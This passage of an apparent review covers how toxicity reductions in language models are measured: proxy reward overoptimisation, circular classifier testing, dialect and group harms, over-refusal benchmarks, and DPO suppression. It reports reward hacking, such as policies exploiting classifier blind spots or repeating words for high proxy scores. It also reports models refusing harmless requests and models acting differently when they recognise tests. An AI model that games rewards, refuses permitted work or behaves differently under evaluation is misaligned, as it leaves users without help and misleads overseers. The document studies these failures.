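With k at 1, an unfamiliar text with a score of 3.0 and a variance of 2.5 gets 3.0 − 2.5 = 0.5, so it ranks below a familiar text with a score of 1.5 and a variance of 0.2, which gets 1.3. Bou and colleagues calculate this kind of variance for their toxicity reward but train only on the average, so the penalty would be a natural addition to their method.

Yang and colleagues used a weak proxy with 70 million parameters and a gold reward model with 7 billion. Under ordinary reinforcement learning against such a proxy, the gold score collapsed after a few thousand steps, and one response that kept repeating "ensure", "quality" and "integrity" scored 7.1 on the proxy but −0.9 on the gold reward. They tested the remedies with best-of-n, drawing up to 12,500 responses for each of 1,000 prompts, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 8.4. With a single proxy,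 the gold score began to fall at large n. The variance penalty and the ensemble each gave clearly better gold scores. This is encouraging for such a small proxy, but the test does not show whether the remedies would still work over thousands of steps of reinforcement learning.

Neither remedy helps with errors that all the models share. If five reward models have errors of the same size and half of the error variance is common to all of them, averaging the five removes only 40% of the variance, and averaging more models can never remove more than 50%. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reviews evidence that shared errors matter in practice. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately resisted overoptimisation better than ensembles whose members shared pretraining and differed only in fine-tuning, but even with separate pretraining, some failures were common to every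 member. The review also cites a finding that disagreement among reward models fine-tuned from one language model was only weakly related to their errors. Members need some freedom to differ, and according to *UMM-RM* (2025), ensembles that trained small add-on weights throughout the network did better than ensembles that varied only the final layer.

For toxicity, the ensemble's members are most likely to share errors that come from the oracle's labels, such as low toxicity scores for polite contempt, because they all learn from those labels.

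### When the oracle has blind spots

In these experiments the gold reward is right by definition. Gao and colleagues point out that real training has a second source of overoptimisation, the gap between the labels and what people want, which their set-up cannot capture. A toxicity classifier used as an oracle has this gap too, because it stands in for human readers. A policy trained on the classifier can learn the classifier's mistakes, just as a policy trained on a proxy does.

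In an invented example, an untreated model answers a provoking prompt with an open insult 30% of the time, with polite contempt for some group 20% of the time, and harmlessly the other 50%. The reward is the negative of the classifier's score. The last column is calculated from the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective in the previous section, with a penalty factor of 0.1.

| Continuation | Share before training | Classifier's score | Share after training |
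|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 50% | 0.02 | 77% |
| Polite contempt | 20% | 0.05 | 23% |
| Open insult | 30% | 0.90 | about 0.01% |

The measured toxic rate falls from 30% to almost zero, but readers would find a much smaller improvement, with hostile continuations falling from 50% to 23%. Contempt becomes slightly more common because it replaces some of the insults.

The outcome is worse if the classifier also scores harmless text too high. Suppose the harmless continuations mention the group by name and score 0.15, while the contemptuous ones contain no telltale words and score 0.02. Training then raises the share of contemptuous continuations from 50% to 59%, but the measured toxic rate stays practically zero because both scores are far below the cut-off of 0.5. Perspective makes both kinds of mistake, as earlier sections described, but how often they combine like this in a trained model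 is an open question.

The form of the reward affects how strongly training changes the policy. When the reward is the negative of a toxicity probability, it cannot rise above zero, and training has less effect once most texts score close to zero. With the same penalty factor, a reward difference of 0.02 makes one text only 22% more likely relative to another. Raw classifier outputs have no such ceiling. Joselowitz and colleagues' oracle could return scores above 4, so a policy could keep increasing its reward by making already inoffensive text score as even less toxic.

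### Why the same classifier cannot reveal the problem

Hartmann and colleagues argue that much of the field's testing has been circular. Researchers used Perspective's scores to label training data, then tested the resulting models with Perspective or on benchmarks labelled with it. Developers also used Perspective to filter pretraining text, so some of its errors were in place before any detoxification began. A model that has learned the classifier's errors does well on such a test because the test's scores or labels contain the same errors.

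The argument can be put as a sum. The share of continuations that readers would call toxic is

*flagged share × (share of flagged texts that are toxic) + unflagged share × (share of unflagged texts that are toxic)*

A toxic rate from the training classifier measures only the share of texts it flags, which training directly lowers. The reward does not penalize toxic texts that the classifier misses, and in the example above, training increased their share of the unflagged texts. Running the same classifier on more prompts would narrow the confidence interval around the flagged share but would not show how many unflagged texts are toxic.

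This is a strong argument against taking a circular result at face value, but it does not show that such results are wrong. Hartmann and colleagues base it on how researchers have used Perspective and do not estimate the size of the error. In the DeepMind study, however, filtering the training data with Perspective also lowered the toxicity that human raters saw, so a circular test can correctly show the direction of the change, at least when the improvement is large.

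### Checking the result from outside

*Dr. Post-Training* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct measurement of how a training classifier's scores differ from those of other classifiers. The study used PPO to train the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo, with a hate-speech classifier as the reward. Four classifiers then scored the model's continuations of 500 held-out prompts, and the results were averaged over five training runs. The average toxicity score, which is different from the share of continuations classified as toxic, was 0.20% with the reward classifier, 0.85% with toxic-bert, one of Unitary's open classifiers, and 6.98% with da-electra.

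The 35-fold gap between the first and last figures may mean very little, because da-electra appears to be a Danish model and its scores for English text may be unreliable. The fourfold gap with toxic-bert is more informative, but it does not prove that the policy had exploited the reward, because one classifier may give harmless text higher scores than another.

Comparing two training methods under each classifier avoids this problem. Hu and colleagues also tried versions of PPO that skip sampled continuations likely to push the model in the wrong direction. The two best versions ended with roughly a tenth of ordinary PPO's toxicity score under all four classifiers. If the improvement came only from the reward classifier's quirks, it would be unlikely to be nearly the same size under the other three.

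In other comparisons, the result changed with the judge. TIDE's lead over RAD on GPT-2 Large, described earlier, almost disappeared when Detoxify replaced Perspective. In a 2025 competition for rewriting toxic sentences politely, the system described in *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* (2025) came first in several languages on the automatic score, but fell to third when the organisers judged the entries again with a language model trained on human preferences. Rewriting is a different task from continuing a prompt, but in either task a system that wins under one judge may not win under another.

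A second judge is only useful if it makes different mistakes from the first. *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation* (2024) trained a toxicity reward on comments from one of Jigsaw's competitions and found the same relative results with Perspective and with an open classifier. Using both guards against changes in Perspective but is less useful for revealing blind spots, which classifiers trained on Jigsaw's labels may share. A better second judge would be trained on labels from different raters using a different definition of toxicity.

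The second judge also must not be used in training. Welbl and colleagues filtered their model's output with a separate BERT classifier so that Perspective would not both filter and grade it. A developer can stop training when an independent judge's scores start to worsen while the reward is still rising. But the model is then selected partly by that judge's scores, so the final figure should come from a third judge or from people.

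A fluency check is easy to run and catches a different failure. The evaluator can measure how improbable a continuation is under the original model, or ask raters whether it makes sense. Either method would expose the response that kept repeating "quality" and the fragments from Bou and colleagues' failed first round. *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) builds a similar check into the reward itself, because a generator is likely to drift towards unnatural text that a toxicity classifier misjudges if the reward gives too much weight to that classifier's score. A fluency check doesn't catch polite contempt, however, because polite contempt is fluent.

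People who read the generated text can notice when a classifier's toxicity score has improved but the text hasn't. *DExperts* (2021), which introduced the method of that name, reported a human study alongside its Perspective scores. The study used 120 non-toxic prompts and 960 pairs of continuations, each pairing DExperts with either GPT-2 or one of three other treatments. Three raters per pair judged which continuation was less toxic, which was more fluent and which was more relevant. They picked DExperts as less toxic more often than every alternative and found it about as fluent as GPT-2, so in this case the human ratings supported the classifier's result.

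A comparison like this shows which of two methods is better, but not how much toxicity the classifier missed. To measure that, raters have to read continuations that the classifier did not flag. The human study by Welbl and colleagues included extra high-scoring texts, so it was better suited to finding false alarms than misses. Misses take more reading to find because they are scattered among many harmless texts. If raters read 300 unflagged continuations and find nothing hostile, the true share of hostile texts could still be as high as 1%, which may be more than the toxic rate the classifier reports.

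## What a lower toxic rate costs and what it can hide

A toxic rate can fall because a model has become less abusive or because it has become less useful. A model that generates no text has a toxic rate of zero, and so does a chat model that answers every request with an apology. A safety classifier doesn't reveal the loss of usefulness. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026), a paper on how training produces refusals, points out that the classifier Llama Guard 3 would correctly label the refusal of a harmless request as "safe". Testers therefore need other measurements to tell the two causes apart.

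### Checking that the text is still usable

Most papers report perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts a text:

*perplexity = exp(−average log probability per token)*

A model that gives every token in a text a probability of 1 in 20 has a perplexity of 20, and lower is better. Singh and colleagues measured perplexity on Wikipedia articles, which tests whether the treated model can still predict ordinary writing but not how well it writes. *Detoxification for LLM* instead used a separate model, LLaMA2-7B, to score the treated model's continuations. This method gives repetitive text better scores because repetition is easy to predict. UniDetox, one of the treatments the paper compared, lowered GPT2-XL's perplexity from 17.5 to 11.3, but the text also became less varied.

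A common measure of variety, Dist-2, divides the number of distinct two-word sequences by the length of the text. In one example from Singh and colleagues, the model continues an angry question with text that ends "I'm a writer. I'm a writer. I'm a writer." Detoxify gave the continuation a toxicity score of 0.0007, and the paper presents the example as a success. Those nine words contain three distinct pairs, for a Dist-2 of 0.33, whereas nine words without repetition would score 0.89. The untreated model repeated itself in other examples, so the treatment may not be the cause. Dist-2 can't detect nonsense, since a string of random words would score very well.

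HSPD, the rewriting method from *Detoxification for LLM*, had the lowest toxicity in most of that paper's comparisons, but it roughly halved the variety of the text, with GPT2-XL's Dist-2 score falling from 0.43 to 0.22. The paper acknowledges that outputs may become more "template-like". For LLaMA2-7B, Dist-2 fell from 0.41 to 0.21 and perplexity rose from 7.5 to 18.4, but accuracy on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, fell only from 40.9% to 38.6%. Multiple-choice questions require no writing, so task accuracy can stay high while the prose gets much worse.

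In the DeepMind study by Welbl and colleagues, human raters found the treated models' continuations about as comprehensible, grammatical and consistent with the prompt as the untreated model's. The differences were at most 1% for comprehensibility, 4% for grammar and 1% for consistency. However, a rater who judges one text at a time can't notice that a model has stopped writing about some subject or has become worse at reading some kinds of English.

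### Dialects and identity groups

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, tested for this kind of loss. They applied four detoxification methods to GPT-2 Medium: further training on non-toxic comments, PPLM, GeDi, and an output filter that kept the least toxic of ten continuations. They measured perplexity on non-toxic tweets in African-American English and on versions of the same tweets in a dialect associated with white Americans. Because the paired tweets have the same meaning, a difference between them is unlikely to come from the topic. They also measured perplexity on 1,000 non-toxic tweets containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

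The treatments raised perplexity on all three sets of tweets, but more on those in African-American English and those that mentioned minorities. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on the white-associated tweets and by 4.3 on the tweets that mentioned minorities. Untreated GPT-2's perplexity was already about three times as high on African-American English as on white-associated English. As Xu and colleagues increased GeDi's strength, this ratio rose to almost 400.

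The figure of 400 probably overstates the practical loss. Perplexity becomes enormous if a method gives a few of a text's tokens a probability close to zero. GeDi's default strength made perplexity nearly infinite, so the main comparison used a hundredth of that strength. But perplexity can't measure any loss from the output filter, because the filter leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

Xu and colleagues therefore also asked crowd workers to compare 30-token continuations from treated models with those from untreated GPT-2. The prompts were the first halves of 50 tweets in each dialect, and three workers judged each comparison. The treated models were less toxic, but all except the one with further training were also less fluent. On African-American English prompts, every treated model was more likely than GPT-2 to change the subject. Workers preferred GeDi's continuations for relevance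 half as often on these prompts as on the others. The sample is small, and workers unfamiliar with the dialect may have misjudged its fluency or style, though a change of subject is easier to recognise than either.

Welbl and colleagues found a similar decline in performance in a larger model that they trained from scratch on filtered web pages. Their strictest filter raised loss, the logarithm of perplexity, by 0.17 on the least toxic test documents and by 0.90 on the most toxic, which multiplies perplexity by about 1.2 and 2.5. Overall, the filtered model predicted text about as well as an unfiltered model less than a third of its size. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, accuracy fell from 50.1% to 34.9%. Some of the damage may come from less varied training text, since the filter removed most of the documents.

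Welbl and colleagues compared the effects of filtering across groups using Wikipedia sentences from BOLD about actors and ethnic groups, along with tweets in the two dialects. Before filtering, the model predicted sentences about female and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. Filtering increased the loss more for sentences about women. The unfiltered model had a lower loss on sentences about Hispanic Americans than on those about European Americans (3.46 against 3.68), but filtering increased the loss more for Hispanic Americans than for any other ethnic group. It also widened the existing gap in loss between the dialects.

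Comparing each group's loss before and after treatment is sensible, because some groups' text was harder to predict from the start. But even a small change in loss can hide a large change in what the model writes. Suppose an output filter accepts each possible text with a probability of at least ε. Welbl and colleagues show that

*increase in loss per token ≤ −log(ε) ÷ number of tokens*

If a biased filter rejected 99 of every 100 texts that mention women, ε would be 0.01. The loss on a 100-token text could rise by at most 0.046 per token, which would raise perplexity by about 5%, even though the system would hardly ever write about women. To detect this, a tester would have to count how often the generated text mentions each group.

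### How a classifier's errors become the model's

Xu and colleagues attribute these losses to the labelled comments that all four methods rely on. Classifiers trained on such comments tend to score dialect and group names as toxic, and this error affects each kind of treatment differently. Filtering the training text removes harmless documents along with abusive ones, so the model has fewer examples of the dialect to learn from. Steering makes the misjudged words less likely wherever they could occur.

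Training with a reward from such a classifier also makes harmless mentions of a group rarer. This may not change the toxic rate, because the scores can all be below the cut-off, as in the example in the previous section.

It is unclear whether the newest methods avoid this. The main results for HSPD, GLOSS, and Singh and colleagues' final-layer edit include perplexity and other checks of quality or accuracy, but none compares dialects or measures how well the model handles harmless text about minorities.

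The way these methods work gives some reason to worry that they remove harmless mentions of groups and features of dialect. The small hate-speech model that guides HSPD presumably favours the names of the groups under attack, so HSPD may suppress those names, although its preference for rewrites close to the original meaning should preserve some of them. The HSPD paper also says that rewriting removes "non-standard spellings" and treats this as expected, but many dialect spellings are non-standard. Singh and colleagues' word-by-word deletion test could pick out a group name that the classifier misjudges. Duan and colleagues' list of obscenities seems less likely to affect harmless mentions of groups. Repeating the 2021 tests on all three methods would settle the question.

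### Refusing harmless requests

In a chat model, overcautious training more often shows up as a refusal. XSTest and OR-Bench measure this with harmless requests that look dangerous. Llama-2-7B, for example, refused to explain how to "kill a Python process", a routine way to stop a program, giving as one reason that it could not help with harming a living being.

Testers have to decide what counts as a refusal. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses a language model to sort replies into direct answers, direct refusals and indirect refusals, and counts both kinds of refusal. A search for phrases like "I cannot" takes less compute but can miss a reply that politely avoids the question.

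Al Hasan and Biswas report recent figures for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The last column gives the share of OR-Bench's harmful requests that received an unsafe answer.

| Model | Harmless requests refused, OR-Bench | Harmless requests refused, XSTest | Harmful requests answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 1.6% | 11.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 4.2% | 0.3% |
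| Teuken-7B | 4.6% | 11.1% | 9.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.04% | 0% | 13.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.3% | 0.7% | 4.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen-2.5-72B rarely refused harmless requests and gave no unsafe answers to the harmful ones, so a model can avoid unsafe answers without frequently refusing harmless requests. Refusal rates can vary widely with the choice of prompts. Airavata refused two in five harmless requests on OR-Bench but fewer than one in fifty on XSTest. XSTest is small enough that Teuken's 11.1% refusal rate on it has a margin of error of almost 4 points.

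Refusal rates also differ across groups. Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of ToxiGen's harmless prompts overall, but 16.3% of those about Jewish people and 11.5% of those about Latinos. When someone wrote that they were proud to be Jewish, Llama-3-8B refused to respond, saying it could not provide anything that might seem discriminatory. This resembles the loss Xu and colleagues measured in GPT-2, except that users can see a refusal.

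Ordinary benchmarks can miss over-refusal. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) tested two jailbreak defences, Self-Reminder and RPO. With either defence, the model refused fewer than 1% of questions on science, maths and coding benchmarks, but its refusal rate on XSTest rose by 8.3 percentage points with Self-Reminder and 16.1 with RPO.

Developers of leading commercial models report low over-refusal in some areas and more in others. Anthropic reports "very low rates" of over-refusal for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on prompts about its usage policy, user wellbeing and bias. It also found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in cybersecurity coding tasks much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but refused more harmless ones too.

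A separate classifier can also block a harmless request that the model would have answered. When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, about 8% of the tasks in one independent index, mostly science questions, went to an older model instead, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. The testing company Vals AI published one set of scores that included the older model's answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure, so readers can see how the safeguards affect the results. Anthropic later retrained its biology classifier with harmless uses spelled out in detail so that it would block far fewer of them, according to the company's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*. The same approach might help toxicity classifiers, though neutral mentions of a group may be harder to specify than permitted uses of biology.

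### Whether the toxic behaviour is gone

A model with a low toxic rate under test conditions may still be able to write abuse. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) compares the internals of GPT-2 Medium before and after preference training with DPO.

Lee and colleagues focused on the model's feed-forward layers, which contain thousands of units called neurons. Each neuron has a value vector, a fixed list of numbers that is multiplied by the neuron's activity and added to the model's representation of the text. Some value vectors make particular words more likely, and the researchers used a classifier trained on Jigsaw's comments to find those that do this for swearwords and insults.

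DPO lowered the model's average Perspective score on the challenging prompts from 0.453 to 0.208, while perplexity on Wikipedia text rose only from 21.7 to 23.3. Yet the weights barely changed, and the toxic vectors stayed practically the same. Many tiny changes in earlier layers shifted the model's representation of the text so that it activated those vectors less. When Lee and colleagues made the vectors easier to activate again, the score rose back to 0.458. They conclude that DPO bypassed the model's ability to write toxic text without removing it.

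Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) revised this account in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* after studying four models. They set chosen neurons in the original model to their average activity after DPO and measured how much of DPO's effect this reproduced. For Llama 3.1-8B, DPO lowered the average Detoxify score from 0.496 to 0.241. Changing only the 256 neurons whose value vectors were most closely aligned with toxicity lowered it to 0.488, about 3% of the full effect. The original explanation worked best on GPT-2 Medium, the model for which Lee and colleagues had proposed it, where the share was 24%.

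The rest of the effect came from small shifts in neurons throughout the network. Slightly more than half of the neurons moved away from toxicity and the others moved towards it, leaving a net reduction. When Yang and colleagues copied only the shifts away from toxicity into the original models, the score fell to 0.278 for Llama 3.1-8B and to 0.138 for Mistral-7B, compared with 0.191 for Mistral-7B after DPO. Some reduction was expected because they had selected these neurons for moving away from toxicity, but its size indicates that the widespread shifts can account for most or all of DPO's effect. Their analysis treats toxicity as a single direction in the model's representation, and a trial with several directions on GPT-2 Medium gave less clear results.

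The two studies disagree about which neurons matter, but both find that DPO leaves the capacity for toxic text largely in place. Duan and colleagues found that switching off the 500 most toxic vectors hardly reduces toxicity, which also fits the revised account better. Yang and colleagues suggest that such shallow changes may be a consequence of preserving language quality, since DPO discourages the model from departing far from its original behaviour. They did not test this by varying the strength of that restraint.

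Suppressed behaviour can return after further training, even when nobody intends it to. This may have happened in the models described earlier, which Kini and colleagues tested and which had been trained to reason step by step, but the results don't show what happened inside those models.

Deleting toxic directions from the weights, as GLOSS does, comes closer to removal. But the edited models still wrote some toxic text, and a lower score alone can't show that later training wouldn't restore the rest. Keeping toxic text out of pretraining leaves the model with less to unlearn, but it can also make the model less useful for detecting toxicity, which matters if it is meant to moderate comments or recognise when a user is being abused. When Welbl and colleagues built a toxicity classifier on the internal representations of their most strictly filtered model, its F1 score was 0.73, compared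 with 0.78 for the unfiltered model.

### What defenders of the methods reply

Researchers who develop these methods argue that moderate treatment does little damage to a model. GLOSS reduced Qwen3-8B's average toxicity score by 44%, while its perplexity rose from 10.6 to 11.4. Duan and colleagues' control, random deletions of the same size, raised perplexity to 13.8, so targeting the edit reduced the damage. Singh and colleagues' edit left Mistral-7B's average accuracy on seven reasoning and knowledge tasks at about 70%. When they varied the edit's strength, perplexity stayed close to its original level at low and moderate settings and rose sharply only at high ones.

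These results are good evidence that detoxification need not ruin a model, but they don't show that the damage is always small. At the settings Singh and colleagues chose, perplexity rose by 19% for Mistral-7B and by 36% for a version of it trained to follow instructions. A variant of the method that made stronger edits only when a classifier predicted toxicity did better on Mistral-7B, lowering toxicity further and raising perplexity by 11%. However, if the classifier wrongly flags a dialect as toxic, the stronger edits will mostly affect that dialect's speakers, and an average over Wikipedia text would hardly show this.

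Welbl and colleagues regard the loss of coverage as "not necessarily unavoidable", particularly if future classifiers are less biased. Their results also show that speakers of African-American English can benefit from detoxification. After the strictest filtering, the average human toxicity rating fell from 0.11 to 0.02 for prompts in that dialect and from 0.10 to 0.04 for prompts in the other. The samples are too small to determine which group benefited more.

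Suppression may also be enough for some uses. If a company runs a chat model on its own servers, users can't retrain it, and the company can repeat its tests whenever it changes the model. Those users need the model to behave well in the product, including under deliberate attack, and a dormant ability to write insults may never affect them. The argument is much weaker for a model that anyone can download, because its developer can't control what later training brings back.

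## What the toxic rate says about harm to people

A model's toxic rate is only one part of an estimate of the harm it does. The others are how often people send prompts like those in the test, who reads the output and what it does to them. Roughly,

*harm = conversations × failure rate × readers per failure × harm per reader*

worked out separately for each kind of conversation and then added up. The test supplies only the failure rate, and only for conversations that resemble its prompts.

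Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations a day, and one in a thousand contains a hostile prompt like those in the test. The model fails in 2% of those conversations and in 0.01% of the rest.

| Conversations | Number per day | Failure rate | Toxic outputs per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 1,000 | 2% | 20 |
| All others | 999,000 | 0.01% | about 100 |

The ordinary conversations produce five times as much toxic text as the hostile ones, although the model is 200 times less likely to fail in each one. A developer who halved the toxic rate on the test would reduce the daily total only from about 120 toxic outputs to 110. If 5% of conversations were hostile, they would account for about 1,000 of roughly 1,100 toxic outputs, and the same improvement would cut the total almost in half.

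Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, recommend a similar calculation. They multiply a model's failure rate on a benchmark (one minus its refusal rate) by the share of real requests in that category. The table applies their formula to their figures for Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024. (Their own printed results for violence and sexual content don't match the formula.)

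| Category | Failure rate | Share of real requests | Failures per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 2.2% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 4.9% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 19.4% | 0.79% | about 1,500 |
| Sexual content | 15.2% | 5.93% | about 9,000 |

The failure rate for sexual content is three times that for hate, but the expected number of failures is 130 times as high because people ask for sexual content much more often. This calculation assumes that real requests are as hard to refuse as the benchmark's. It also leaves out failures on ordinary requests, which caused most of the toxic output in the invented example.

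### How much toxic text real conversations contain

The shares of real requests in that table come from *WildChat*, one of the few large public collections of chatbot conversations. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) gathered about a million conversations by giving free access to OpenAI's models to anyone who agreed to share their chats. They ran two classifiers, Detoxify and OpenAI's moderation service, on every message. At least one classifier flagged 10.5% of user messages and 6.6% of the chatbot's replies, while both flagged 3.7% of user messages and 2.5% of replies. The higher figures are partly due to an unusually low Detoxify cut-off of 0.1.

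Little of this was abuse in the sense used in toxicity tests. Of the user messages that OpenAI's service flagged, 88.5% were sexual. A few people sent many of the prompts that drew flagged replies. One widely shared jailbreak for erotica was sent 3,903 times by only 211 users, and it drew a flagged reply 62% of the time.

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, collected another million conversations from a website where people could try 25 models and compare their answers. OpenAI's moderation service flagged at least one message in 5.4% of them. Sexual content appeared in 62% of the flagged conversations, harassment in 39% and hate in 7%.

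*ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) labelled 10,166 user prompts to Vicuna, one of these models, with some help from classifiers. It classed 7.1% as toxic, including many polite requests for toxic text. At its recommended cut-off of 0.7, Perspective flagged 2.7% of the toxic prompts, so using it to estimate how often users send such prompts would give a figure far too low.

All three collections probably overstate how common hostile prompts are in everyday use, because the services were free and anonymous and many visitors came to test the models. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, reanalysed the English part of LMSYS-Chat-1M and warn against treating its rates as typical of deployed chatbots. They found that the share of opening messages flagged for harassment differed more than fifteenfold between models, even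 after they removed duplicates. Users wrote those messages before seeing a reply, so the models' behaviour in the conversation could not have provoked them.

Most of the eightfold difference in toxic output between two versions of Vicuna seems to come from what users asked for. OpenAI's service flagged replies in 2.7% of conversations with the 13-billion-parameter version and 21.6% of those with the 33-billion-parameter version. But users had sent flagged messages in 3.2% of conversations with the smaller model and 22.8% of those with the larger one.

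### Whether test scores follow failures in use

No published study appears to have compared toxic rates on RealToxicityPrompts with how often people receive toxic text from the same models. The closest evidence comes from OpenAI, which can see both its test results and its users' conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compared the two for the reasoning versions of four GPT-5 models, using real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave as the test. As in OpenAI's other tests, the figures below are rates of rule-breaking, not toxicity scores.

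| Model | Hate, test prompts failed | Hate, per 100,000 real replies | Harassment, test prompts failed | Harassment, per 100,000 real replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 11.7% | 11.4 | 24.1% | 32.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 15.9% | 38.0 | 29.4% | 70.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1% | 17.8 | 19.0% | 56.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7% | 39.0 | 21.0% | 63.4 |

From each model to the next, test results moved in the same direction as real use for both hate and harassment, in all six comparisons. But the sizes of the changes did not match, so a developer who looked only at the test could be misled when comparing models that were not consecutive. GPT-5.4 failed half as many hate prompts as GPT-5, yet its hateful replies were more than three times as common in real use.

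The test did worse in other categories. Across all nine, it predicted the direction of change in 16 of 27 cases, and in only 7 of the 13 where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Three of the six misses were in extremism, where every model passed all the prompts. The test therefore showed no change, while the real rate rose from 0.1 per 100,000 replies for GPT-5 to 4.6 for GPT-5.4. Once a model passes every prompt, the test can't show further improvement and may miss a modest decline.

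Real rates also depend on OpenAI's changes to its system prompts after release and on changes in what people ask. Williams and colleagues found that the rate in a typical category varied more while one model was in use than between successive models. Some of the mismatch may therefore come from changes that no test of the model could have predicted.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. A detector in the same study classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. Those tests covered coding, mathematics and scheming, so the figures don't show how recognisable toxicity prompts are, though a list of crude provocations is probably easy to identify as a test.

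Williams and colleagues propose replaying real conversations instead. They take a recent conversation up to one of the user's messages, have the new model write the next reply, and count the failures. This method correctly predicted the direction of 12 of the 13 larger changes. Its estimates were usually within a factor of two to five of the real rate, but one was 21 times too low. Williams and colleagues attribute that error mainly to differences between the replay's set-up and the live product. For harassment, the method did slightly worse than the provoking prompts, predicting two of three directions correctly.

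Outsiders have no access to private conversations, so *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tried the same method with WildChat. The predicted rates were typically within about a factor of three of the real ones, even though the conversations were two to three years old. That is too imprecise to detect a 20% improvement, but precise enough to distinguish a failure that occurs once in a thousand replies from one that occurs once in a hundred thousand.

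An older comparison is more favourable to tests on provoking prompts. Zheng and colleagues gave several models 50 jailbreak prompts and separately counted the flagged replies in conversations on their website. The last column below is calculated from those counts.

| Model | Jailbreak prompts that drew a flagged reply | Conversations with a flagged reply |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 16% | 0.2% |
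| Claude-2 | 18% | 0.8% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 34% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4 | 34% | 1.5% |
| Vicuna-13B | 66% | 2.7% |
| Alpaca-13B | 74% | 3.4% |

The models rank in the same order in both columns, apart from one tie. However, there are only six models, the jailbreak prompts came from the same website, and OpenAI's moderation service judged both sets of replies. The test also understates the differences between models. Alpaca failed less than five times as many test prompts as Llama 2, but its share of conversations with a flagged reply was 19 times as high.

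### Whether safety benchmarks measure the same thing

Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, tested whether safety benchmarks all measure the same underlying property of a model. If they did, it would matter little which one a developer used. They compared five benchmarks that all take their categories from AI companies' usage policies. They collected replies from 13 open models to each benchmark's prompts, then scored every reply with all five benchmarks' judges.

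The choice of judge mattered at least as much as the choice of prompts. ForbiddenQuestions' own judge rated 97% of replies to the benchmark's prompts unsafe, while other judges rated between 12% and 45% of the same replies unsafe, depending on whether they looked for any ethical concern or for specific harmful details. The judges disagreed most about replies to HarmEval, whose creators had used Perspective to select highly toxic prompts. Khan and Hadfield-Menell suggest that prompts chosen for toxic wording often lead to borderline replies, whereas prompts with a specific harmful answer make failures easier to recognise.

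They then checked whether different benchmarks rank models similarly on particular kinds of harm. If "hate" is a stable property, a model's rank on hate in one benchmark should be closer to its rank on hate in another than to its rank on fraud, for example, in the same benchmark. For fraud and deception, the average rank correlation between benchmarks was 0.84, slightly above the 0.81 correlation with other categories in the same benchmark. For hate, harassment and violence, it was only 0.39 between benchmarks, compared with 0.72 with other categories in the same benchmark. A model's rank on hate therefore depended more on the benchmark than on anything specific to hate.

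This is a serious problem for toxicity testing, since hate and harassment are the categories closest to toxicity. But the analysis is exploratory and covers 13 models. It also matches categories by their labels, so two benchmarks may give different results because one has prompts that request slurs and the other has prompts that request threats. The safest and least safe models ranked about the same on each benchmark. The rankings differ mostly for models in the middle, where developers most often need a close comparison.

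Averaging several benchmarks into one score does not solve this. Stanford's HELM Safety suite averages five benchmarks. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an audit of the suite, found that several underlying dimensions predicted models' responses far better than one did. So two models with the same average can have quite different weaknesses.

Most benchmarks also don't measure how bad each failure is. Of the 210 that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 79% rely mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates, and only 36 distinguish levels of severity. A toxic rate has the same limitation, because it counts a mild insult and a credible threat equally. A treatment that removed a hundred mild insults but left every threat would look very successful.

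### Who reads the text and what it does to them

In the example at the start of this section, the 20 toxic outputs from hostile prompts mostly go to people who were trying to provoke the model, and the other 100 go to people who weren't. Someone who pastes in a jailbreak to get erotica is unlikely to be hurt by receiving it, while an unprompted insult to a teenager asking for homework help could do real damage. Because the test uses adversarial prompts, it may represent the less harmful outputs.

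That reasoning fails when the person who asked for the text isn't the one who reads it. A user who gets a model to write a hundred abusive messages can send them all to one victim. The conversation would contain no complaint, because the user would be satisfied.

A chatbot can also publish its replies directly. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, answers people in public on the social network X. In July 2025 it posted antisemitic messages there, including praise for Hitler, and this handful of failures reached a very large audience. xAI apologised and blamed a change to code outside the language model, which it said had led Grok to echo extremist posts by users. If that explanation is right, even thorough testing of the model alone could have missed the problem.

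The effect on each reader is the hardest part of the chain to measure. Hartmann and colleagues cite research linking online abuse to worse mental health, the silencing of marginalised people and violence. That research concerns abuse by people, and it is unclear how far it applies to chatbots. Threats from a chatbot may frighten users less because it can't attack them in person, but contemptuous replies may hurt more if users have come to rely on it.

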